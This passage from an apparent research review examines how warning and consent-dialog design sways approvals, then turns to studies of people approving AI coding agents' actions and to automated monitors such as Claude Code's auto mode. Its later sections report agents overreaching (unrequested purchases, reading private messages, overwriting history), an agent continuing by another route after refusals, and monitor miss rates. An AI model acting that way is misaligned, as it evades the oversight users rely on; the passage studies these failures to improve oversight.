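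The extra clicks in Firefox's SSL warning may not explain why its users clicked through 37 points less often than Chrome's. Firefox required three clicks and Chrome one, but for malware and phishing warnings Chrome required two and Firefox only one, and Chrome's users still clicked through more often. The two browsers also showed their SSL warnings in different circumstances. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, which removed warnings that people would probably have obeyed. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the gap. Firefox also remembered when a user had decided to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on each visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited another nine times would therefore have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

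*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of design by showing a copy of Firefox's warning to randomly chosen Chrome users. The study recorded 130,754 warnings across all the versions it tested. Users clicked through 67.9% of Chrome's own warnings and 56.1% of the copies, so the design accounted for about 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The copy left out Firefox's final confirmation box, which might have accounted for another eight points.

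Felt and colleagues then tried to find out which part of the design mattered, mostly by ruling things out. When they restyled the copied warning with Google's colours, buttons and links, the click-through rate was 55.8%. With almost 20,000 warnings per version, that is good evidence that the restyling changed behaviour by no more than a point or two. However, the restyling altered the look of the whole page, so this result is little evidence about the effect of making one answer stand out. Removing the picture of a guard made no difference either. Chrome's own warning had a click-through rate of 68.9% with a picture of a policeman added and 66.5% with a picture of a criminal. The copied warning's extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who took the first step past the warning also took the second. The remaining possible explanations were the text, the layout and the default button.

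The effect was much larger when Google redesigned the warning to favour the safe answer. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues call this "opinionated design" in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), and it is a clear case of protective styling. The old warning made the two answers equally prominent. The new one had a bright blue button for going back to safety, and people who wanted to continue had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link. It also replaced the text about certificates with a short message that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information.

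The team tested the new wording and the new look separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome and measured *adherence*, the share of warnings after which people turned back.

| Text | Design | Adherence | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

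The new wording raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the new design raised it by another 26. After Google released the grey version to everyone, adherence among users who shared their statistics rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably doesn't explain much of the rise. But most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so we can't tell from this result whether the effect would last for people who see hundreds of agent prompts a week.

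Yellow did worse than grey. The team had expected the opposite, because safety standards associate yellow with caution. The blue button may have stood out less on yellow. The result gives deployers reason not to assume that a colour that looks like a warning will work as one.

The new warning improved people's understanding much less than their adherence. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 survey answers about the text of the new warning and of four existing ones, all shown in the same plain layout. When people were asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let in malware or let a hacker read the email, 49.2% chose the right answer with Google's new text and 37.7% with its old text. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%. When the warning concerned a bank's website, 18% correctly picked bank statements as the information at risk with either text, and most people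 chose "all of the above".

The survey used a plain layout, so it didn't measure what people understood after seeing the blue button. The text that helped people understand the threat barely changed their behavior in the field test, whereas the styling did change it without adding any facts about the threat.

The experiment has two gaps that matter for approval prompts. First, the new design both added a blue button and hid the other answer, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the 26-point rise. The cookie experiments suggest that hiding the other answer contributed most. Testing a version with a blue button and a visible link would have separated the two effects. Second, Felt and colleagues didn't know which warnings signalled real attacks. Adherence may have risen most when people were in danger, or just as much for broken but harmless websites. They also worried that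 some users would miss the "Advanced" link and think they were stuck, or switch browsers. They watched Chrome's help pages for complaints and saw none from people who couldn't find the link.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later adopted much the same approach. *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes separate goals for comprehension and adherence, and reports that the designers met them. It defines adherence as the user not proceeding to a potentially unsafe site, especially if they don't fully understand the situation. That makes sense for a browser, where someone who turns back usually misses only a web page, but a reviewer who refuses whatever they don't understand could stop much of an agent's useful work.

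### Making people look at the key fact

Other designs emphasise the evidence instead of an answer. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people online to rate three browser games. The third game appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight software, and a box asked for permission to install it. The publisher was "Microsoft Corporation" for some participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of some letters, for others. This spelling was the only clue that anything was wrong. The 2,277 people who reached the box each saw one of 12 designs.

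| Design | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary box | 61% | 63% |
| Pop-up asking people to check the publisher | 55% | 68% |
| Publisher's name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% |
| Highlight that slides to the name, then a delay | 31% | 60% |
| Same highlight, then a swipe across the name | 32% | 67% |
| Retyping the name | 32% | 60% |

With the ordinary box, people were almost as willing to install software from the impostor as from Microsoft. The last three designs blocked the install button until people had waited or done something with the publisher's name. They roughly halved installations from the impostor and left installations from Microsoft about the same. Tests of whether each design widened the gap between the two publishers gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. Preselecting "reject" did not produce this improvement in judgement.

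Even so, noticing the clue often didn't stop people from installing the software. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 31 of 96 installed the impostor's software, and 23 of those could later pick out the misspelt name from a list. In pilot tests, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Ruth, too, can read an odd-looking address because a prompt makes her and still not question it.

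The second experiment used a permission request, which is closer to an agent's prompt, and the results were less encouraging. A game asked either to store a cookie or to read every file on the computer. With the ordinary box, 51% of people granted the dangerous request and 57% granted the harmless one. With the sliding highlight and a five-second delay, the figures were 27% and 36%, and doubling the delay reduced them to 19% and 24%. The delay made people less likely to grant either request, so it seems to have worked mainly as obstruction. Only retyping significantly widened the gap between the two approval rates, and only when the researchers excluded people who granted the dangerous permission but could later identify it. Most groups had fewer than 40 people, so the experiment could have missed smaller improvements.

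Colour lost its advantage once people had seen the box many times. In the third experiment, 872 people spent up to five minutes repeatedly clicking "yes" in a box with a status line that didn't matter. Then the line changed to an instruction to click "no" and finish early. After a median of 50 or more repetitions, only 14% obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared in the ordinary box, and 15% did when the text was yellow on black. Cutting the repetitions to 22 raised the yellow-on-black rate only to about 20%. With designs that made people wait or act first, between 44% and 74% obeyed. These results may overstate how well the more irritating designs work, because annoyed participants had more reason to try the "no" button.

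A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups who had seen the box only a few times, to measure the effect of repetition itself. When the box had no attention-drawing design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. Some of the attention-drawing designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the changing text did not.

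That resilience makes approval slower. Even after practice, retyping took about 16 seconds per box, compared with about one second for the ordinary box, which would add more than four hours across the boiler firm's 1,000 requests. Swiping across the text took under five seconds once people had learned how, so it seems more practical for an office. A deployer could also reserve the slower design for actions that are hard to undo.

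### More refusals without better judgement

In *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (2011), an earlier study by Bravo-Lillo's group, 733 people responded to four existing security warnings and two redesigned versions of each, in low-risk and high-risk situations. Some of the redesigns improved people's understanding and made them more motivated to take the safest action, but the researchers could not show that people responded differently to high and low risk. The same problem appeared in the access review, where preselecting "reject" made people refuse more often but no better at choosing what to refuse. An adherence rate like Chrome's 58.3% reflects both a general reluctance to approve and the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which formal statistical methods can separate.

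A general rise in refusals can still be worthwhile, depending on how rare harmful requests are and how much damage they would do. Suppose the boiler firm preselected "Cancel" and its staff responded as the German students did, with the approval rate falling by 5.7 percentage points for harmful requests and 6.5 for legitimate ones. Among 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, the change would stop about one more harmful request and block about 64 more legitimate ones. The firm might gladly accept that trade if the harmful request would have wiped the customer database, but 64 blocked requests is a lot if it would only have sent a boiler quote to the wrong Martin Hale.

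## Why does styling change some choices and not others?

Ticking the boxes in advance on a German shop's cookie banner greatly changed people's answers, but preselecting "accept" in the access review changed almost nothing. There are four main explanations for why styling sways people: it may save them effort, look like advice, determine which answer they notice, or change what happens when they do nothing. Each explanation implies that styling will matter in different situations.

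### How strong defaults are

Researchers have studied defaults most. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-out choice with an opt-in choice. In an opt-out choice, the option applies unless the person declines it; in an opt-in choice, the person has to ask for it. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), a unit that lets researchers compare studies with different outcomes. For yes-or-no choices, the rise was about 27 percentage points.

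That figure is probably too high for an approval prompt. It is the gap between two opposite defaults, and the analysis left out comparisons with a forced choice, which is what a neutral prompt offers. If the two defaults had equal and opposite effects, each would differ from a neutral prompt by about 14 points. An opt-out default also takes effect when someone does nothing, whereas a preselected "Allow" often still needs a click.

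The results also varied widely around the average. The default clearly raised uptake in 46 of the 58 results, had no clear effect in ten and clearly lowered uptake in two. Only about 2% of the variation came from sampling error, so the effect of defaults must have differed greatly between studies.

### Saved effort

One explanation for the default effect is that keeping a preselected answer takes less thought and fewer clicks than changing it. To test this explanation and two others, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each mechanism. The ratings for ease didn't predict the size of the effect (p = 0.75), but this was a weak test because hardly any of the studies made switching difficult. Switching can be very difficult in real life, as when Chile replaced the tick box for opting out of organ donation with a notarised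 statement.

Studies that deliberately add effort do find an effect. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) reports an average effect of *d* = 0.67 for making an option inconvenient, although this is based on five results, with a range of 0.14 to 1.19.

Styling can save people effort without changing their answers. In the access review, preselecting "accept" made people faster but hardly changed what they accepted. It may only have saved them clicks on access rights they would have accepted anyway.

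Effort probably matters more to people in a hurry. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, and pooled them with four pilots. Defaults had a larger effect when people had little time to decide, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. A deployer who tests on unhurried volunteers could therefore find no bias in a prompt that would sway Ruth when she has 40 requests waiting.

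### A default read as a recommendation

Ruth might also assume that whoever set up the software preselected "Allow" for a good reason. Jachimowicz and colleagues call this *endorsement*, and their coders rated it from 0 to 2. Each extra point was associated with a default effect about 0.32 larger in *d*. This is only a correlation, and the coders were guessing what participants had thought, but the paper also cites a study in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

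If that is right, a preselected answer may influence people more at work than on a cookie banner. Most people know that a website's owner wants their data, but employees usually assume that their company's software is meant to help the company.

Telling people that a prompt's styling is nudging them might not remove the effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that nudges work about equally well whether or not people are told about them, and whether people decide automatically or deliberately. Their effect did depend on whether the person already wanted the option. The finding about deliberation is hard to reconcile with White's result on time pressure, unless time pressure does something other than make people less deliberate.

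### Attention to the brighter option

There is little good evidence that people choose an answer because it stands out. The 2023 meta-analysis found only two results on changing an option's appearance. Their average effect was large (*d* = 0.81), but the range, from −5.84 to 7.47, is so wide that the average is practically uninformative.

In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, recalled their choices less accurately and regretted them more often. The poor recall suggests they weren't paying much attention, and the regret suggests the button led some of them to answers they didn't want. A default button can both attract attention and save effort, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the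 difference.

Attention would explain why hiding an answer matters so much more than colouring one. People who look at a prompt with two buttons side by side will probably see both, even if one is grey, but they may never see an answer inside a menu. If attention is the reason, colour should matter more in a prompt with four or five answers than in one with two, though the cookie experiments didn't test that.

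Position could have a similar effect. Graßl and colleagues note that "Agree" was always on the right in their experiments, close to the "Continue" button, which made it slightly easier to reach than "Do Not Agree". Even their plain banner may therefore have favoured agreement.

### Mistaken beliefs about doing nothing

A default can change the outcome without changing what anyone does. Jachimowicz and colleagues give the example of two organ donation forms. One asks people to tick a box if they want to be a donor, and the other asks them to tick it if they don't. Someone who skims the page and leaves the box blank becomes a donor only under the second form. Closing a cookie banner works the same way, and many of the Americans in the browsing experiment were wrong about what closing the banner did.

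The closest evidence in the meta-analysis concerns *endowment*, the sense that the preselected option is the status quo. Defaults that the coders thought would create this sense had effects about 0.31 larger, although the p-value rose from 0.044 to 0.081 under a more cautious calculation. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because people can be right about what the status quo is.

Endowment may help explain the access review. The staff already had the rights, so keeping them was already the status quo, and preselecting "accept" may have added little. With an approval prompt, the status quo is less clear. Ruth's email hasn't gone out yet, which should favour refusal, but she has already given the agent the task, so stopping the agent may feel like the change.

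### The dispute over publication bias

These averages could be too high if there is *publication bias*, meaning that researchers and journals publish successful experiments and leave out failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large default effects were missing from the literature. Filling the apparent gaps raised their average from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests can be wrong when results vary this much.

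The evidence looks weaker for *nudges* in general, meaning changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and originally reported an average *d* of 0.45 overall, later corrected to 0.43, and 0.62 for defaults. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data, and the overall average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average was 0.12, with the evidence about evenly balanced between some effect and none. When the reanalysis used only the most precise result from each study, that group's average rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

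In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title.

An average near zero doesn't mean that every nudge fails. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. If that average is near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire, and researchers must have left most of those failures unpublished. The data fit just as well if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. In the two correction models that Replication Index reran, the positive effects alone still average 0.26 and 0.44. (That doesn't tell a deployer what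 to expect from a new design, because the calculation leaves out the designs that backfire.)

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, think the argument over the average effect of nudges is misguided. The largest effect of a food "nudge" in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. Averaging that with the effect of text-message reminders about bedtime doesn't help predict the effect of a new design. They also suggest that researchers may not bother to study defaults because everyone already knows they work, which would make the published average for nudges too low.

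I find their point about averages persuasive for approval prompts, where the useful evidence comes from similar prompts and similar users.

 

Results from trials outside universities are another reason to expect styling to have modest effects. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges studied in academic journals raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials run by two nudge units.

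### Habituation

A reviewer may answer hundreds of similar prompts, whereas people in most nudge studies choose only once. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested how people respond to a familiar kind of dialog by showing 12 versions of a consent request to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted. Polite wording lowered consent, although research in social psychology had suggested it would raise it. Button labels that presented the decision as voluntary also lowered consent.

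Böhme and Köpsell think that people had clicked through so many licence agreements that they accepted anything similar automatically. They used response times and visits to the online help to separate careful answers from automatic ones. But the experiment didn't follow individuals as the habit formed, and a simpler explanation for the effect of the button labels is that people learn they can say no when a label presents the choice as voluntary.

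If habits do carry over in this way, people could approve an agent's actions automatically from the first day when the prompt looks like every other pop-up. Repetition then strengthens the habit, as it did for the people who missed a new instruction in a box they had dismissed dozens of times.

Habituation can weaken the effect of color and strengthen the effect of button position. Someone who has stopped looking at a dialog box won't notice a brighter button, and yellow text had little effect on people who had seen the box many times. But someone who always clicks in the same place will choose whatever answer the designer puts there.

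### Why a high approval rate is hard to raise

Some of the variation in these experiments follows arithmetically from the starting approval rate. In their second experiment, Graßl and colleagues found that preselecting refusal multiplied the odds of agreeing by 0.47. If *p* is the starting approval rate and *r* is the odds ratio, the new rate is *rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*). The table uses this formula to show how three starting rates would change under that effect and under an equally strong effect towards approval, which divides the odds by 0.47.

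| Starting approval rate | After a push against approval | After an equal push towards approval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 68% |
| 90% | 81% | 95% |
| 97% | 94% | 98.6% |

The same change in odds moves the approval rate by 18 points when people are evenly split, but when they approve 97% of requests, it lowers the rate by only about three points or raises it by about one and a half. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict how people will respond to an AI agent, because the odds ratio comes from British people answering cookie banners on invented websites.

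Even for those people, the ratio wouldn't convert directly into group rates, because Graßl and colleagues estimated it for individuals who differ from one another. Suppose 80 out of 100 people always approve and the other 20 approve half the time, so the group approves 90% of requests. The push would leave the 80 unchanged and lower the other 20's approval rate from 50% to 32%, so the group's rate would fall to about 86%, not the 81% in the table.

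When people already approve nearly every request, a small change in the approval rate can still matter a great deal for oversight. At the boiler firm, a rise in approvals from 97% to 98.6% would cut refusals by more than half, from 30 per 1,000 requests to about 14. Some of the lost refusals might have stopped a harmful action.

### Pushing with and against habit

In the cookie and access-review experiments, styling that favoured the answer people already tended to give had little effect on the overall result, less than styling that went against it. Preselection had a detectable effect on the British participants and the access reviewers only when it favoured refusal, and hiding "accept" changed far more of the Americans' answers than hiding "reject" did.

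Habit is a natural explanation, and Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of cookie banners may have formed it. In their first experiment, people said they hadn't read 40% of the requests at all. When the designs favoured refusal, 36.1% of participants varied their answer at least once, about nine times the share when the designs favoured agreeing.

The unfamiliar designs may even have disrupted the habit of agreeing on banners that didn't push people toward either choice. If agreement had started at 94%, as in the first experiment, the measured effects of preselection and obstruction would have lowered the average across the eight banners to roughly 85%, but it was 53.2%. Perhaps a few odd banners made people stop and think about all of them, although the second group of participants may also have differed from the first.

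But the American results can be explained without giving habit a special role. Hiding "reject" stopped about two-thirds of the people who would have chosen it from doing so, and hiding "accept" stopped about 70%. The proportions were similar, but hiding "accept" changed far more people's choices because far more people wanted to accept in the first place.

The first British experiment is also inconclusive. Its estimate for preselecting "Agree" was an odds ratio of 1.64, with a range from about 0.5 to 6.7. That range easily includes 2.1, which would be as strong as the push towards refusal in the second experiment.

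The access review is harder to explain by arithmetic, because reviewers accepted only 57.8% of rights when nothing was preselected, which left plenty of room for more. But the groups were small, and these students had no obvious habit of approving access rights, so the status quo explains their behaviour at least as well as habit does.

Another possible explanation is that nudges work best when they favour something a person already wants. The British participants may have wanted to refuse cookies all along and needed only a small nudge to break their routine. If so, a nudge against approval would affect Ruth much less, because she wants most of her emails sent. The access review counts against this idea, because preselecting "reject" removed about as many needed rights as excessive ones.

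The German cookie banner fits the habit explanation least well. Ticking the boxes in advance had a very large effect, even though it pushed people towards accepting, which was supposedly their usual answer. The results could be reconciled if people habitually press whichever button closes a prompt. The ticked boxes would then have changed what that button did, without anyone having to press a different one.

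A better test would take people who approve about half of all requests and use styling to push them equally hard towards approval and towards refusal. If approvals rose as much as they fell, the pattern in the earlier experiments would probably be due to the ceiling rather than habit. The habit explanation would also be weaker if newcomers to a prompt showed the same lopsided response as people who had answered it for months, or if a push towards approval produced a large rise among experienced reviewers who still refused often.

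## What have studies of AI agents' own prompts found?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, most participants approved a clearly dangerous command when an AI agent's prompt asked for their approval. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was also announcing that an automated check would become the default in Claude Code. Smaller studies from 2025 and 2026 changed what a prompt showed or which answers it offered.

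### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

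Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two points. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed only six of the commands that testers refused, so using both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In normal use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so late in a session the testers did little better than someone refusing 3% of prompts at random. Habituation is the obvious explanation for the decline, but some of it may have come from differences between testers. Those who approved everything quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report randomising when the dangerous prompt appeared.

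The 13.6% could be higher or lower in ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ruth does when an agent emails her firm's customers, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Each tester saw just one dangerous prompt, so the data can't distinguish a few vigilant reviewers from a large group who each catch one in seven. Anthropic also doesn't report the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless commands that testers approved. And it didn't vary the prompt's styling, so the study can't show whether a different design would have helped.

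People seem to catch far more when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. The players were volunteers who knew the game was a test, so their results are a poor guide to daily work. They also often refused harmless commands. For example, 45% of the time they blocked a command that only clears out old build files.

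The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs a script stored in the project. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

### What people do in normal use

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve permission prompts by reflex. That may be right, but people may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more decisions they might dislike, and because rejecting one can be a normal way to ask for changes. The 39% shows that Claude Code's users are willing to turn the agent down, but not that they would read permission prompts more carefully if these looked more like plans.

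Many actions never trigger a prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these incidents, more than twice as many as uninformative prompts did. Restyling prompts can't help people who no longer see them, though it might make others less eager to turn them off.

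Developers describe their own habits more favorably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that without broad permissions, "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

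These are self-reports from people who chose to answer a survey about AI agents, and Anthropic's results suggest that people read carefully less often than they think. The survey is more useful for showing what gets reviewers' attention. About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A quarter focus on the command or the title, so the wording of that line may influence reviewers more than the colour of the buttons does.

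A refusal may also achieve less than the reviewer expects. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the earlier refusals. Agents often look for another way to finish a job after a refusal, which is useful if the reviewer objected only to the method. But if Ruth refuses an email because she doesn't want Mr Hale to have the quote, she won't want the agent to share it with him through a link instead.

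### The automated check that replaced many prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check in Claude Code, called auto mode, which uses a second language model to review the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. The second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands that the user's rules don't already allow. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. It reasons at length and decides again only if its first decision is to block. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse from the agent can't influence the decision.

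When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The check blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

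The August announcement also compares manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

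How well the check performs also depends on what it is supposed to catch. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real sessions from six developers through auto mode to see whether it stopped actions that went beyond what the user had already approved, such as deleting a folder in a different project. Auto mode stopped 6 of the 291 they identified, or 2.1%. ConLeash, a tool they had built to track the limits of each approval, caught 278. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the actions using its definition of a limit, whereas auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. Still, it shows that the 89% from Anthropic's experiment applies to clearly dangerous commands, and a reviewer may care about other kinds of mistake. For example, an email sending a quote to the wrong Martin Hale would look ordinary if the model had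 no information about which customer Ruth meant.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would soon become the default in most of its Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team subscribers. Other ways of reducing approval prompts have also spread. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do little damage, cut prompts by 84%. People therefore review a shrinking share of what agents do.

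### Giving reviewers more evidence

In their test of four approval prompts, Hossain and colleagues also measured how well people understood the requests, how long they took to respond and how hard the work felt. The requests concerned email, cloud documents and purchasing. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. The researchers don't report assigning them to prompts at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

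| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Plus exact details of the tool request | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Plus user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
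| Same facts, reorganised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

With each addition, people understood more and approved fewer harmful requests, but they also worked harder and took longer. Showing the full log instead of the short description added about 22 seconds per request, or just over six hours across the boiler firm's 1,000 requests. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, but by much less than approvals of harmful ones, so people weren't just refusing more of everything.

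The comparison between the last two rows matters most for styling because both prompts contained the same facts. The log listed events in chronological order. The reorganised version quoted the user's original restriction at the top and put the relevant history beside the pending action. It used a single statement just above the buttons to explain that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give them to the auditor. The reviewer still had to work out that this broke the user's rule, because the prompt didn't include that conclusion.

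The estimated drop in harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8, so reorganising the facts may have had no effect. The 95% range for approvals of legitimate requests runs from a drop of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5, so the change may also have blocked useful work. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

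This is the closest thing to a styling test on an agent's prompt, but it differs from the cookie experiments. It makes the evidence stand out, whereas those experiments mostly made an answer stand out. The statement above the buttons also connects two events that appear separately in the log, so the reviewer has less to work out. Even with that help, people did no better when the harm depended on a longer chain of steps, approving 7 of 30 such requests with each version.

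The statement's accuracy depends on the software that writes it. The volunteers saw correct statements, but in a separate test the monitoring program missed 10.8% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer may see a confidently worded statement that leaves out the problem. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong statements.

The same program can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with one agent, blocking cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while the harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. As in Anthropic's study, software prevented more harm than the reviewers did, although the two tests used different requests.

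### Letting people set rules in advance

If prompts wear people out, one remedy is to let them answer some in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were what Yan calls *overreach*, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's private messages without being asked.

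One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged as doubtful, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. They could let the agent go ahead automatically, require it to ask first, or forbid the action.

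| | Approved every action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

People who set their own rules let through the most overreach. They chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Some of that high rate could reflect who was answering, since anyone who chose "never" for an action got no prompt about it. But the gap is still large in the last row, which includes the actions that rules settled automatically. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 points less overreach than the group that reviewed everything, with a range of 8.1 to 32.1. The gap with the screened group is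 less certain, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample. The experiment doesn't show what caused the result. Perhaps choosing "ask first" made people feel that they had already been careful, or requests seem more reasonable once they are specific. Before the simulated day, people in this group had said "never" to many of the same actions, yet they later approved 24 of 56 of these actions when a prompt appeared.

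Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. More than 80% of people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm their flight, which many would welcome. When that action is excluded, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, and the groups' ranking stays the same.

All three groups had the same "Allow" and "Deny" buttons, and Yan preselected none of the rules, so what surrounds a prompt can change people's answers a good deal. In the screened group, seven in ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with about four in ten for people who reviewed everything, yet the screened group approved overreach at least as often. Showing people fewer, riskier requests didn't make them stricter, at least over 18 actions, which is a small reason for caution about products like auto mode. A longer test might find a benefit, because the people who review everything would have more time to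 grow tired.

Li and colleagues' system, ConLeash, instead offers narrower versions of "always allow". When an agent wants to search a sales folder, for example, the user can allow every search in that folder without allowing searches elsewhere. Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash.

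That suggests people will use narrower permissions if a prompt offers them, but it doesn't show that they judge requests any better. Four of the six tasks included actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, but Li and colleagues don't report how many of those actions participants approved with each prompt. One of the researchers also supervised every session by video call, which may have made participants more polite about the new tool.

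### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

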